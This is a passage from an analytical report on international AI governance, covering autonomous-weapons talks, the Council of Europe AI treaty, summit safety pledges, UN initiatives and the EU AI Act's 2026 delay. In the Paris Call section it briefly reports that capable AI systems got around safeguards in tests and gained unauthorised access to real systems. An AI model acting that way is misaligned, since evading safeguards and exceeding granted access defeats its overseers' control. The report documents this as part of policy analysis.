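A mandate to "elaborate" an agreement is stronger than it sounds. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty. The mandate for autonomous weapons has also moved forward. GGE on LAWS (2022) records that the group's task in 2021 was to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 the task became to elaborate elements of an instrument, and it is now to elaborate an instrument. Leaving the legal form open was a larger concession than the word "elaborate", because Russia or the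 United States can object again when the members have to choose a form.

### How one objection shapes the text

Suppose negotiators score possible texts from 0, which requires nothing, to 10, a complete ban. Of the 128 states, 98 would accept anything up to 8, another 28 anything up to 5, and two nothing above 1. If a two-thirds majority (86 votes) were enough, a text scoring 8 would pass. Under consensus, the strongest text that could pass scores 1. Persuading all 28 middle states to accept 8 would not raise that score, which is why the campaign's growing list of supporters has had so little effect on the wording.

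The two reluctant states also lose little by waiting, because they can go on developing the weapons while the talks continue. In Fearon's bargaining model, a party that loses less from delay can hold out for longer. The majority loses more from having no rule.

Vague wording can let states that disagree accept the same text. A state that wants a treaty can read "instrument" as a future protocol, while a state that opposes one can read it as a set of guidelines. In the example, both could accept a sentence that the first reads as an 8 and the second as a 1. They still disagree, and the disagreement resurfaces when someone has to apply the sentence.

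Consensus is hard to reach even when no state is determined to obstruct it. If each of 128 states had an independent 1 per cent chance of objecting to a paragraph, all of them would accept it only 28 per cent of the time (0.99¹²⁸). Real objections aren't independent, and small states are often reluctant to object alone, though major powers are less so.

The convention's members have deadlocked on other subjects too. After the previous review conference, in 2021, the ICRC regretted that they had again failed to agree on action against mines other than anti-personnel mines, although the harm such mines do to civilians is well documented.

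Yet even if the members could outvote Russia, they could not bind it, because a protocol binds only the states that accept it. Adjustments to the ozone treaty, by contrast, bind even members that voted against them. The veto's distinctive effect is to let states that would not join a protocol prevent the others from writing one in that forum. The United States and Russia would have little reason to do this if a treaty without them did not harm their interests. They may fear that it would stigmatise the weapons or, in the American case, complicate operations with allies that had joined. Their objections are weak evidence of such fears, though, because objecting is so easy that a state might do it merely as a precaution.

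### Landmines and cluster munitions

Governments have gone outside this forum before to ban weapons. In May 1996 the convention's members tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. That October, Canada invited willing states to return within fourteen months to sign a ban. They negotiated it under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed in December 1997. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after the convention's 2006 review conference failed to open negotiations on them. States signed that ban in December 2008, less than two years after the first meeting.

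Both treaties ban their weapons completely and set deadlines for destroying stocks, which makes them much stronger than anything on offer in the consensus forum. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither treaty.

The bans have influenced some countries that never joined them, at least in peacetime. For example, the United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991, and for years its own policy restricted them. The war in Ukraine has severely tested that influence. Russia has used both anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions extensively there, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, announced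 that they were leaving the landmine treaty. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban this way than landmines. Campaigners could show the public people whom mines had maimed, and an inspector can recognise a mine. But a drone that needs a pilot's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other. Treaty members might therefore doubt one another's compliance, whatever non-members were doing.

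### The case for staying

Defenders of consensus argue that a ban accepted only by states without the weapons would change little. It would remove no autonomous drones from the American or Russian armed forces, and it could leave a member without weapons that its enemy still has. The five countries leaving the landmine treaty reasoned similarly. Switzerland, which wants negotiations, still considers the convention the most suitable forum for them.

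The best precedent for this view is the convention's 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. Governments adopted it by consensus before any army had used such lasers widely, and the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have all accepted it. But the ban is narrow. Armies kept the lasers they use to measure distances and guide bombs, and they had other ways to disable soldiers. Giving up autonomy would be a much larger sacrifice, because autonomy lets a drone keep working when the enemy jams its radio link and lets one operator send out many drones at once.

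Another argument for leaving the consensus talks is that a treaty among 98 states could stop its members from buying or hosting autonomous weapons, which would shrink the market for the countries that make them. The effect would depend on which states joined. The main producers are also large buyers, so losing some export customers would probably not persuade them to stop.

Supporters of a treaty can keep working in the forum for two more years and still take a text elsewhere. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked an arms trade treaty negotiated under a consensus rule. Its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020, Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying. A text on autonomous weapons could take the same route in 2028, but that would be worthwhile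 only if supporters kept the text from becoming as weak as the mandate they accepted in November.

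## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

Governments that cannot agree a binding rule with their rivals can try to write one with their allies. The Council of Europe's treaty, the first binding treaty on AI, began this way. Most of the states that negotiated it were democracies, and China and Russia took no part, but the allies still weakened the text to satisfy one another. By early December 2026, 27 months after the treaty opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it, and it was not in force.

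The treaty is a framework convention on AI and its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, which hosted the talks, is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court that applies it. Eleven states from outside the organisation, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, joined the talks as observers, and the European Commission negotiated for the EU.

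A framework convention sets out broad principles and leaves the details to each member. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of this form to a 2020 feasibility study, which gave three reasons for it: detailed duties might be premature, states would accept general ones more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

### What members must do

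The treaty, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, requires members to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and with principles such as equality, privacy, transparency and accountability. For example, if a welfare office uses software that recommends stopping a claimant's benefits, the state must make sure that the office documents the system, the claimant gets enough information to contest the decision, and an authority will hear a complaint. Members must also assess the risks of AI systems and, where appropriate, require tests before first use. They must consider whether to ban some uses, but they don't have to ban any.

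A country with good laws on privacy and discrimination might have to change little. The Explanatory Report, an official commentary on the treaty, states that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights (Council of Europe, 2024). Members can meet many of their duties with existing laws, or even with guidance that has no legal force. Stoyanova argues that abstract wording need not mean weak duties, because human rights law can give it content.

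That may help the welfare claimant, but it would hardly affect a race between states. The treaty does not limit how capable an AI system may be, and it leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a frontier model would therefore be mostly outside the treaty until it released the model.

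### The choice over private companies

Article 3(1)(a) requires members to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Under Article 3(1)(b), a member must also address the risks that all other private companies create, but it can either apply the treaty's principles and duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". It declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration at any time. Because the Explanatory Report accepts voluntary measures, a government could use industry pledges to meet its binding duty to address these risks.

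The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the UK, had wanted the treaty to leave out companies unless a government chose to include them. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) traces this position to American domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators could therefore promise little beyond controlling how the government and its contractors used AI.

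The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default and let governments opt out. It argued that private AI threatens rights as much as public AI does, and the EU was about to regulate companies anyway. The talks stalled over this in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

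Under either model a government could have exempted its companies, but under the Commission's model it would have had to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty, which the American government wanted to avoid. Observers disagree about who won. Hoxtell calls the final text an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls it an opt-out. Neither label fits well, because members may not ignore companies altogether but do not have to apply the treaty's own rules to them.

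Companies had little need to lobby because American firms expected no new rules from the treaty and European firms already faced the EU's AI Act. Their attendance at the plenary meetings dropped considerably after a draft came out in July 2023.

Only three signatories have declared a choice so far. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but didn't say what they would be.

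### National security and defence

The two sides swapped roles on national security, with EU governments insisting on an exemption. Under Article 3(2), members need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. EU governments regard security as a matter for each state and had won the same exemption from the AI Act, so they gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the treaty.

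The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. Its negotiators expected the treaty to become a global standard, and they reasoned that a government such as China's could not join if that meant accepting limits on how its security services used AI. They gave way when the Europeans would not agree. On both issues, then, a party to the talks refused to make an international commitment that it had not already accepted domestically.

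This account of the bargaining rests on seven interviews. It is hard to check because the drafting sessions were confidential, and Stoyanova found nothing about individual states' positions in the public documents from the plenary meetings.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence because the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 puts defence outside the organisation's remit, and the drafters copied the statute's wording. If a police force and an army use the same image-recognition system, the treaty covers ordinary police work but not the military use.

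### The follow-up body

Once the treaty is in force, its members will form a Conference of the Parties. Each member must send the conference a report within two years of joining and at intervals after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help members settle disputes. But its recommendations are not binding, and it has no fixed meeting schedule.

The treaty's Conference of the Parties has no inspectors and cannot punish a party for breaking the treaty. It can restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of its basic principles, but that power is not specific to AI. Each party sets up or designates independent domestic bodies to handle routine oversight. A party can leave the treaty on a little over three months' notice.

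The treaty may have more effect through the European Court of Human Rights, which uses other treaties to help interpret the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the court drew on provisions of a European treaty that Turkey had not accepted. It could use the AI treaty the same way in cases against states that never ratify it. The court's jurisdiction covers the Council of Europe's 46 member states, but not the United States or China.

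### One ratification

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 17 May 2024 | The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty |
| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius, and ten parties sign, including the EU, the UK and the United States |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU ratifies |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory |

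In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's official record, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, still showed one ratification and no date of entry into force. No further ratification has been reported since. Several websites nevertheless say the treaty has taken effect. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, for example, announced that Britain, France and Norway had ratified it and that it would enter into force that November. The official record shows no ratification by any of the three.

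The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The treaty must then wait at least three months after the fifth ratification, so even if four more states had ratified in December 2026, it could not have taken effect before 1 April 2027.

Only the EU has ratified the treaty. That count understates the treaty's support in one way, because the EU acts for 27 countries, more than half of the Council of Europe's members, and none of them has signed separately. But the EU will carry out the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and its other laws, so the treaty changes less there than anywhere else.

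Hoxtell thinks it highly unlikely that the United States will ratify under President Trump. China has not signed, and because it took no part in the negotiations, it can join only by invitation. The Council of Europe can issue an invitation only after the treaty is in force and only if every party consents.

### Depth against participation

Fewer states tend to join stricter treaties. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes this as a trade-off between depth, meaning how much a treaty binds its members, and breadth of membership. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and other EU states sided with the Commission in prioritising breadth for the AI treaty.

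Giving up depth for breadth is a gamble, because negotiators weaken the text before they know who will ratify it. To take invented figures, suppose a treaty's value is its strictness multiplied by the percentage of the world's AI development that it covers. A strict treaty scores 8 and attracts states with 20 per cent of AI development, so it is worth 160. A mild one scores 3 but could also attract the United States, with another 50 per cent, which would make it worth 210. If the United States signs and never ratifies, the mild treaty is worth only 60. With a probability p of American ratification, its expected value is

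60 + 150p,

which exceeds 160 only if p is above 2/3.

That estimate would have been optimistic in 2024. The United States signed the UN conventions on the rights of children in 1995 and of disabled people in 2009 but has ratified neither. It did ratify the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, nearly five years after signing it.

The gamble made more sense for the EU than the example suggests. The AI Act already bound companies in the EU, so accepting a mild treaty instead of a strict one changed little there. It mainly hurt people in other countries whose governments might have accepted a stricter text. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly regretted the unequal treatment of public and private bodies.

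So far the weaker terms have not brought many ratifications either. At the signing, the Council of Europe's secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow quickly. Some of the delay is normal. The cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold, took 31 months to enter into force, though at the same stage it had four ratifications and the AI treaty had one. Hoxtell also blames governments' turn from common rules towards competitiveness and national security. The treaty's mildness may also contribute, because it gives busy parliaments little reason to hurry, even though it makes joining easy.

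### Whether the treaty can grow

Defenders of framework treaties expect them to start with few obligations. The 1985 framework convention on ozone required very little, and governments added the Montreal Protocol two years later. The AI treaty's preamble likewise allows for further instruments on specific issues. The Explanatory Report says that members which do not at first apply the treaty's rules to companies should develop their approaches as their regulation evolves. They could do so by changing their declarations without anyone else's approval, but they could also loosen their commitments the same way.

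The other routes are harder. An amendment takes effect only when every member has accepted it, whereas a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on ozone-depleting chemicals for everyone. A new protocol would not need unanimity but would probably bind only the states that ratified it. The United States, for example, signed the Kyoto Protocol to the 1992 climate convention but never ratified it. Extending the treaty to defence would be harder still, because the Council of Europe's statute excludes it.

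The cybercrime convention is probably the best argument for being patient with the AI treaty. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were the first five countries to ratify the convention, and it now has more than 75 members, including the United States, Japan and the UK. But police forces had a practical reason to want it, because it helps them obtain evidence held abroad, and the AI treaty offers its members no comparable benefit. China and Russia never joined the cybercrime convention, and Russia proposed the rival UN convention. One of Hoxtell's interviewees expects strong regional treaties to lead to weaker UN versions in this way, because states that oppose strict standards try to dilute them.

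## AI summits and voluntary pledges

Governments that do not want to wait for a treaty can sign a voluntary declaration at a summit. They did so at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and a smaller group signed another in Paris on 9 November 2026. Companies also signed some of these texts and made the most specific promises in the series.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

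Britain invited governments and AI companies to a two-day summit at Bletchley Park, where twenty-eight countries and the EU declared that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit's main diplomatic success was that the United States and China both signed, but the declaration committed them to almost nothing. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, points out that it did not aim for enforceable rules to pause frontier development and assess the risks.

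Two other results had more practical effect. Governments commissioned a scientific review, the International AI Safety Report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that public bodies should help test new models before release. British and American government institutes did this for OpenAI and Anthropic models in late 2024, though each company still decided how much access to give.

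### What companies promised in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to:

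- set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards
- explain how the company would test whether a model was near or past a threshold
- describe the safeguards that would keep the risk below it
- say what the company would do if a model crossed it anyway

A company might decide, for instance, that it could not tolerate a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for that ability and add safeguards before releasing any model that had it. If no safeguards could bring the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model at all.

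The companies also agreed to report publicly on how they were carrying out these commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. But each company chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and judged the results, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different limits. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds in time for the next summit. China attended but did not sign their statement, and the governments never agreed on any shared thresholds.

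### How well companies kept the promise

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by around the deadline, counting a draft from xAI. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that had not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before they went to Seoul, so the pledge led to at most nine new ones, and some of those companies might have written one without it.

No official body had the job of checking, so outside researchers did it. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The best framework scored 35 per cent and the worst 8 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would accept or named a level of capability at which it would pause development.

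SaferAI's test was stricter than the pledge, which does not require numerical risk limits, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its pledge. The missing pause points are more troubling, because companies had promised to explain what they would do when a risk became intolerable.

A dispute over Google in 2025 showed how hard it is to settle whether a company has complied with the Seoul commitments, which name no one to decide. Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March and published its first safety report on the model weeks later. In August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

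Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI changed its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. OpenAI's change makes sense in the trust game described earlier, where restraint is the better choice only if the rival is likely to show it too. But if every company makes its promise conditional on its rivals' restraint, one defector can release all the others from their promises.

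### Paris and New Delhi turn to investment

The French government dropped "safety" from the title of the next meeting, the AI Action Summit in February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussions of risk as "not so much deprioritised as excised". President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president followed with a €200 billion fund for Europe. The companies' safety frameworks were due that week, but the presentations on them took place in hotels around the city rather than at the summit.

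The Paris summit's declaration called for AI that is open, inclusive and ethical, but it contained little that anyone could check. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, notes that it had nothing concrete on AI safety and did not mention the report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories, including China, France and India, while ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* counted 60 countries and organisations.

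The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris AI summit agreement, for different reasons. Britain, which had started the summits, complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. The United States objected to the whole direction of European regulation, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

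India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later and focused it on access to AI, skills and economic growth. Nearly ninety countries and organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China. The head of the American delegation nevertheless told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Companies made new voluntary commitments, but these concerned sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Indian ministers announced more than $200 billion of expected investment.

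The United States and China have both endorsed the main declaration at two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi, but neither declaration limited what either country could build.

### The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

By autumn 2026 governments were talking about safety again. On 21 September the leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They wanted mandatory pre-release testing by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crossed certain capability thresholds. A day later,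 *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the number of countries at 21. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original twenty.

Macron hosted the next attempt on 9 November, and this time companies signed too. The first list, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six states:

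- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway

and ten companies:

- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia

The declaration stayed open for new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as new endorsers but left out Sakana AI.

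Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had both signed in Seoul. Only five of the ten companies in Paris had signed there, and several of the others do not build frontier models.

The demand for outside testing became much weaker between September and November. In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing now could keep that promise without allowing more. Five of the six governments on the first list had asked for mandatory testing seven weeks earlier. They may have judged that a weak promise with OpenAI's and Anthropic's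 signatures was more useful than a strong demand without them.

In another passage that seems stricter, the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation. This commitment to comply has no effect where a country has no such standards.

The most concrete promise is probably that developers will have mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, including those still in training or used only inside the company. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, build a shared public repository and exchange warnings of serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and they named nobody to check compliance. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

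The pledge's wording differs between official copies. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy and the host's own, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification. One office may simply have missed a late edit. Treaty negotiators settle on a single authentic text because states may later have to argue over its words, but the signatories of a pledge have less reason to do so.

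### The United Nations

The UN gives every country a seat, including those that the summits mostly left out. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who assess the evidence each year but may not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI with companies and researchers. Neither body deals with military AI or can impose rules. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

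At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to verify risks. He also wanted AI companies held to account as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

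A year is very little time for this. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention two years later, which was fast by the standards of diplomacy. Guterres also leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor would have to do nearly all the persuading. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the UN is equipped for the task, arguing that it generally cannot override sovereign states on technology and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up.

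The Barbados summit also showed what many poorer countries would want in exchange for their support. Its closing document urged governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Developing countries have made a similar demand in the biological weapons talks.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that they would never permit. More than 300 prominent people supported it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026.

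### Why governments choose pledges

The most obvious reason governments choose voluntary pledges over treaties is speed. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and had a signed declaration that November. Negotiators took about two years to write the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which is still not in force. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but can endorse a declaration without Congress's approval.

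A pledge is also easy to leave, which matters when nobody knows how the technology will develop. Suppose a government is considering a rule on testing AI models. The rule will bring it a gain of 2 a year if it suits the technology and a loss of 3 a year if it does not. The two are equally likely, and the government will know which is true after one year. A treaty that really held it to the rule for five years would have an expected value of

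0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5.

A pledge that it could drop after the first year would be worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

The government would refuse the treaty and sign the pledge. But a rival making the same calculation would see only a 50 per cent chance that the government will still be keeping the pledge in the second year. In the trust game, a state would restrain itself only if it put that chance above two-thirds. Being able to leave easily therefore persuades a government to sign, but it also makes the signature less reassuring to other states.

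Voluntary pledges are still valuable as a chance to learn. In 2023 nobody had a settled method for testing whether a model could help build a weapon or evade human control, and a law requiring one method might have made a bad one mandatory. The Seoul commitments let companies try different thresholds and tests in public, where outsiders could compare them. Csernatoni criticizes the summits but accepts that voluntary commitments play a crucial role early in regulating a technology. She objects that they let companies pick which guidelines to follow.

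Politicians get credit for a pledge on the day they sign it, before anyone has done what it promises. Csernatoni calls the result "summit pageantry". Companies have the same motive and may also hope a pledge will make legislation seem unnecessary. In September 2026 President Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

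The major powers may also have no interest in anything stronger than pledges. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, agrees with Wilkinson and colleagues that the United States has little reason to want a treaty. He adds that smaller powers have little to offer the United States, which may suspect them of trying to slow the leaders down so they can catch up. On this view, the summits might have produced only pledges even with better organisers and drafts.

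### Do pledges become law?

Defenders of pledges often describe them as a first step, in which companies try out a practice before legislators make it compulsory. Safety frameworks are their best example in AI. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and the Seoul signatories adopted the idea in May 2024. California has required large frontier developers to publish one since January 2026, less than two and a half years after Anthropic published its own.

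The summit's own contribution is less certain, because California legislators had proposed a similar duty in February 2024, three months before Seoul, in a bill that the governor vetoed. The pledge probably helped by giving developers less reason to fight the duty when legislators tried again. By then, most leading American developers were already publishing frameworks, so the new duty required little more of them.

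California wrote only part of the promise into law. It made publication compulsory but, like the Seoul commitments, let each company choose its own thresholds. The duty comes from the law of one American state, so it gives neither the United States nor China any assurance of the other's restraint.

Guidelines have occasionally turned into treaties between rivals. The International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on nuclear emergencies in 1984 and 1985, and negotiators used them to write the two conventions that followed the Chernobyl accident. This supports the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues to have drafts ready for a crisis. The American guidance on screening DNA orders is less encouraging, because sixteen years after it first appeared, Congress has still not made screening compulsory for every supplier.

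A pledge also becomes law only if someone keeps pressing the same demand for years, and the summits' changing hosts did not do this. Leicht argues that Britain lost control of the series as other governments began to care about AI and brought their own priorities, until France took safety off the agenda altogether. He expects the same in any long negotiation, because each time AI becomes more important, more senior politicians replace the officials who made the earlier bargains and see little reason to honour what was agreed.

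The institutions that governments created for AI safety have changed similarly. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their international network also dropped "safety" from its name. The renaming shows that governments no longer thought "safety" was the most helpful word for them, but it does not prove that the work changed. The British institute still studies the loss of human control over AI.

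The Paris Call and the Barbados summit suggest that safety has not simply lost out to investment, but attention now shifts quickly between the two. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after the safety declaration, Macron's office, the Élysée, published *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026), on industrial leadership and competitiveness. The next morning, Euronews reported in *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) that the groups aimed to "win the AI race".

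## Three separate bodies of AI law: the EU, the United States and China

While governments exchanged pledges at summits, the EU, China and several American states passed AI rules that are binding on companies. The EU has one broad law, which covers the most capable models. The United States has no federal law on frontier AI, but three states have their own. China has a series of narrower rules, which mostly control what AI services tell the public. None of these laws restrains a rival government or limits how capable a model may become.

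### How the EU came to regulate models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required testing, record-keeping and human oversight for "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants. The draft had no rules for general-purpose models, which can write a poem or screen a job application depending on what the user asks.

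OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later. The European Parliament and the member states then added rules for the models themselves, although France, Germany and Italy argued late in the talks for leaving those models to codes of conduct. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025.

A developer that offers such a model in the EU must generally document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Heavier duties apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice,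 published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused but must still comply with the Act.

### The 2026 amendment

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
| --- | --- | --- |
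| Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit or policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
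| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the model duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The official reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. A standard would set out, for example, how the maker of a hiring tool should test it for bias, and a company that followed the standard could presume that it complied with the Act. Without standards, each company would have had to work out what compliance meant. Governments were late too. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese account of the new regime.

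The other argument was competitiveness. A 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed heavy regulation for holding back European companies. When governments adopted the amendment, the Cypriot minister who chaired the talks called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union" (Council of the EU, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The measurable savings are small. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that changing the high-risk timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Even the higher figure is about a thousandth of one per cent of the EU's yearly output. Supporters of the delay can reply that the estimate counts only administrative costs and leaves out losses from products that companies would have held back because the rules were unclear.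 Such losses are plausible, but the Commission did not estimate them, and it skipped a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were technical.

Consumer groups and digital rights campaigners objected that people turned down for a job or a loan by software would wait longer for protection because officials had missed their own deadlines. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the Commission's proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". Daniel Schnurr, of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, thought the extra time for high-risk systems was reasonable. Parliament and the member states removed some of what the critics disliked. The Commission had wanted to excuse companies from registering systems they had judged themselves not to be high-risk, but the final text keeps a simplified registration.

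The critics have a good point about systems already in use. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's guide, a stand-alone system that reaches the market before December 2027 escapes the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 either way. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date gives companies sixteen more months to release products that qualify for it.

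The missing standards justify some delay, since companies could not have followed guidance that did not exist. The Commission first proposed tying the new dates to the arrival of the standards, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. But Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan around, so the duties will not start sooner if the standards are finished early.

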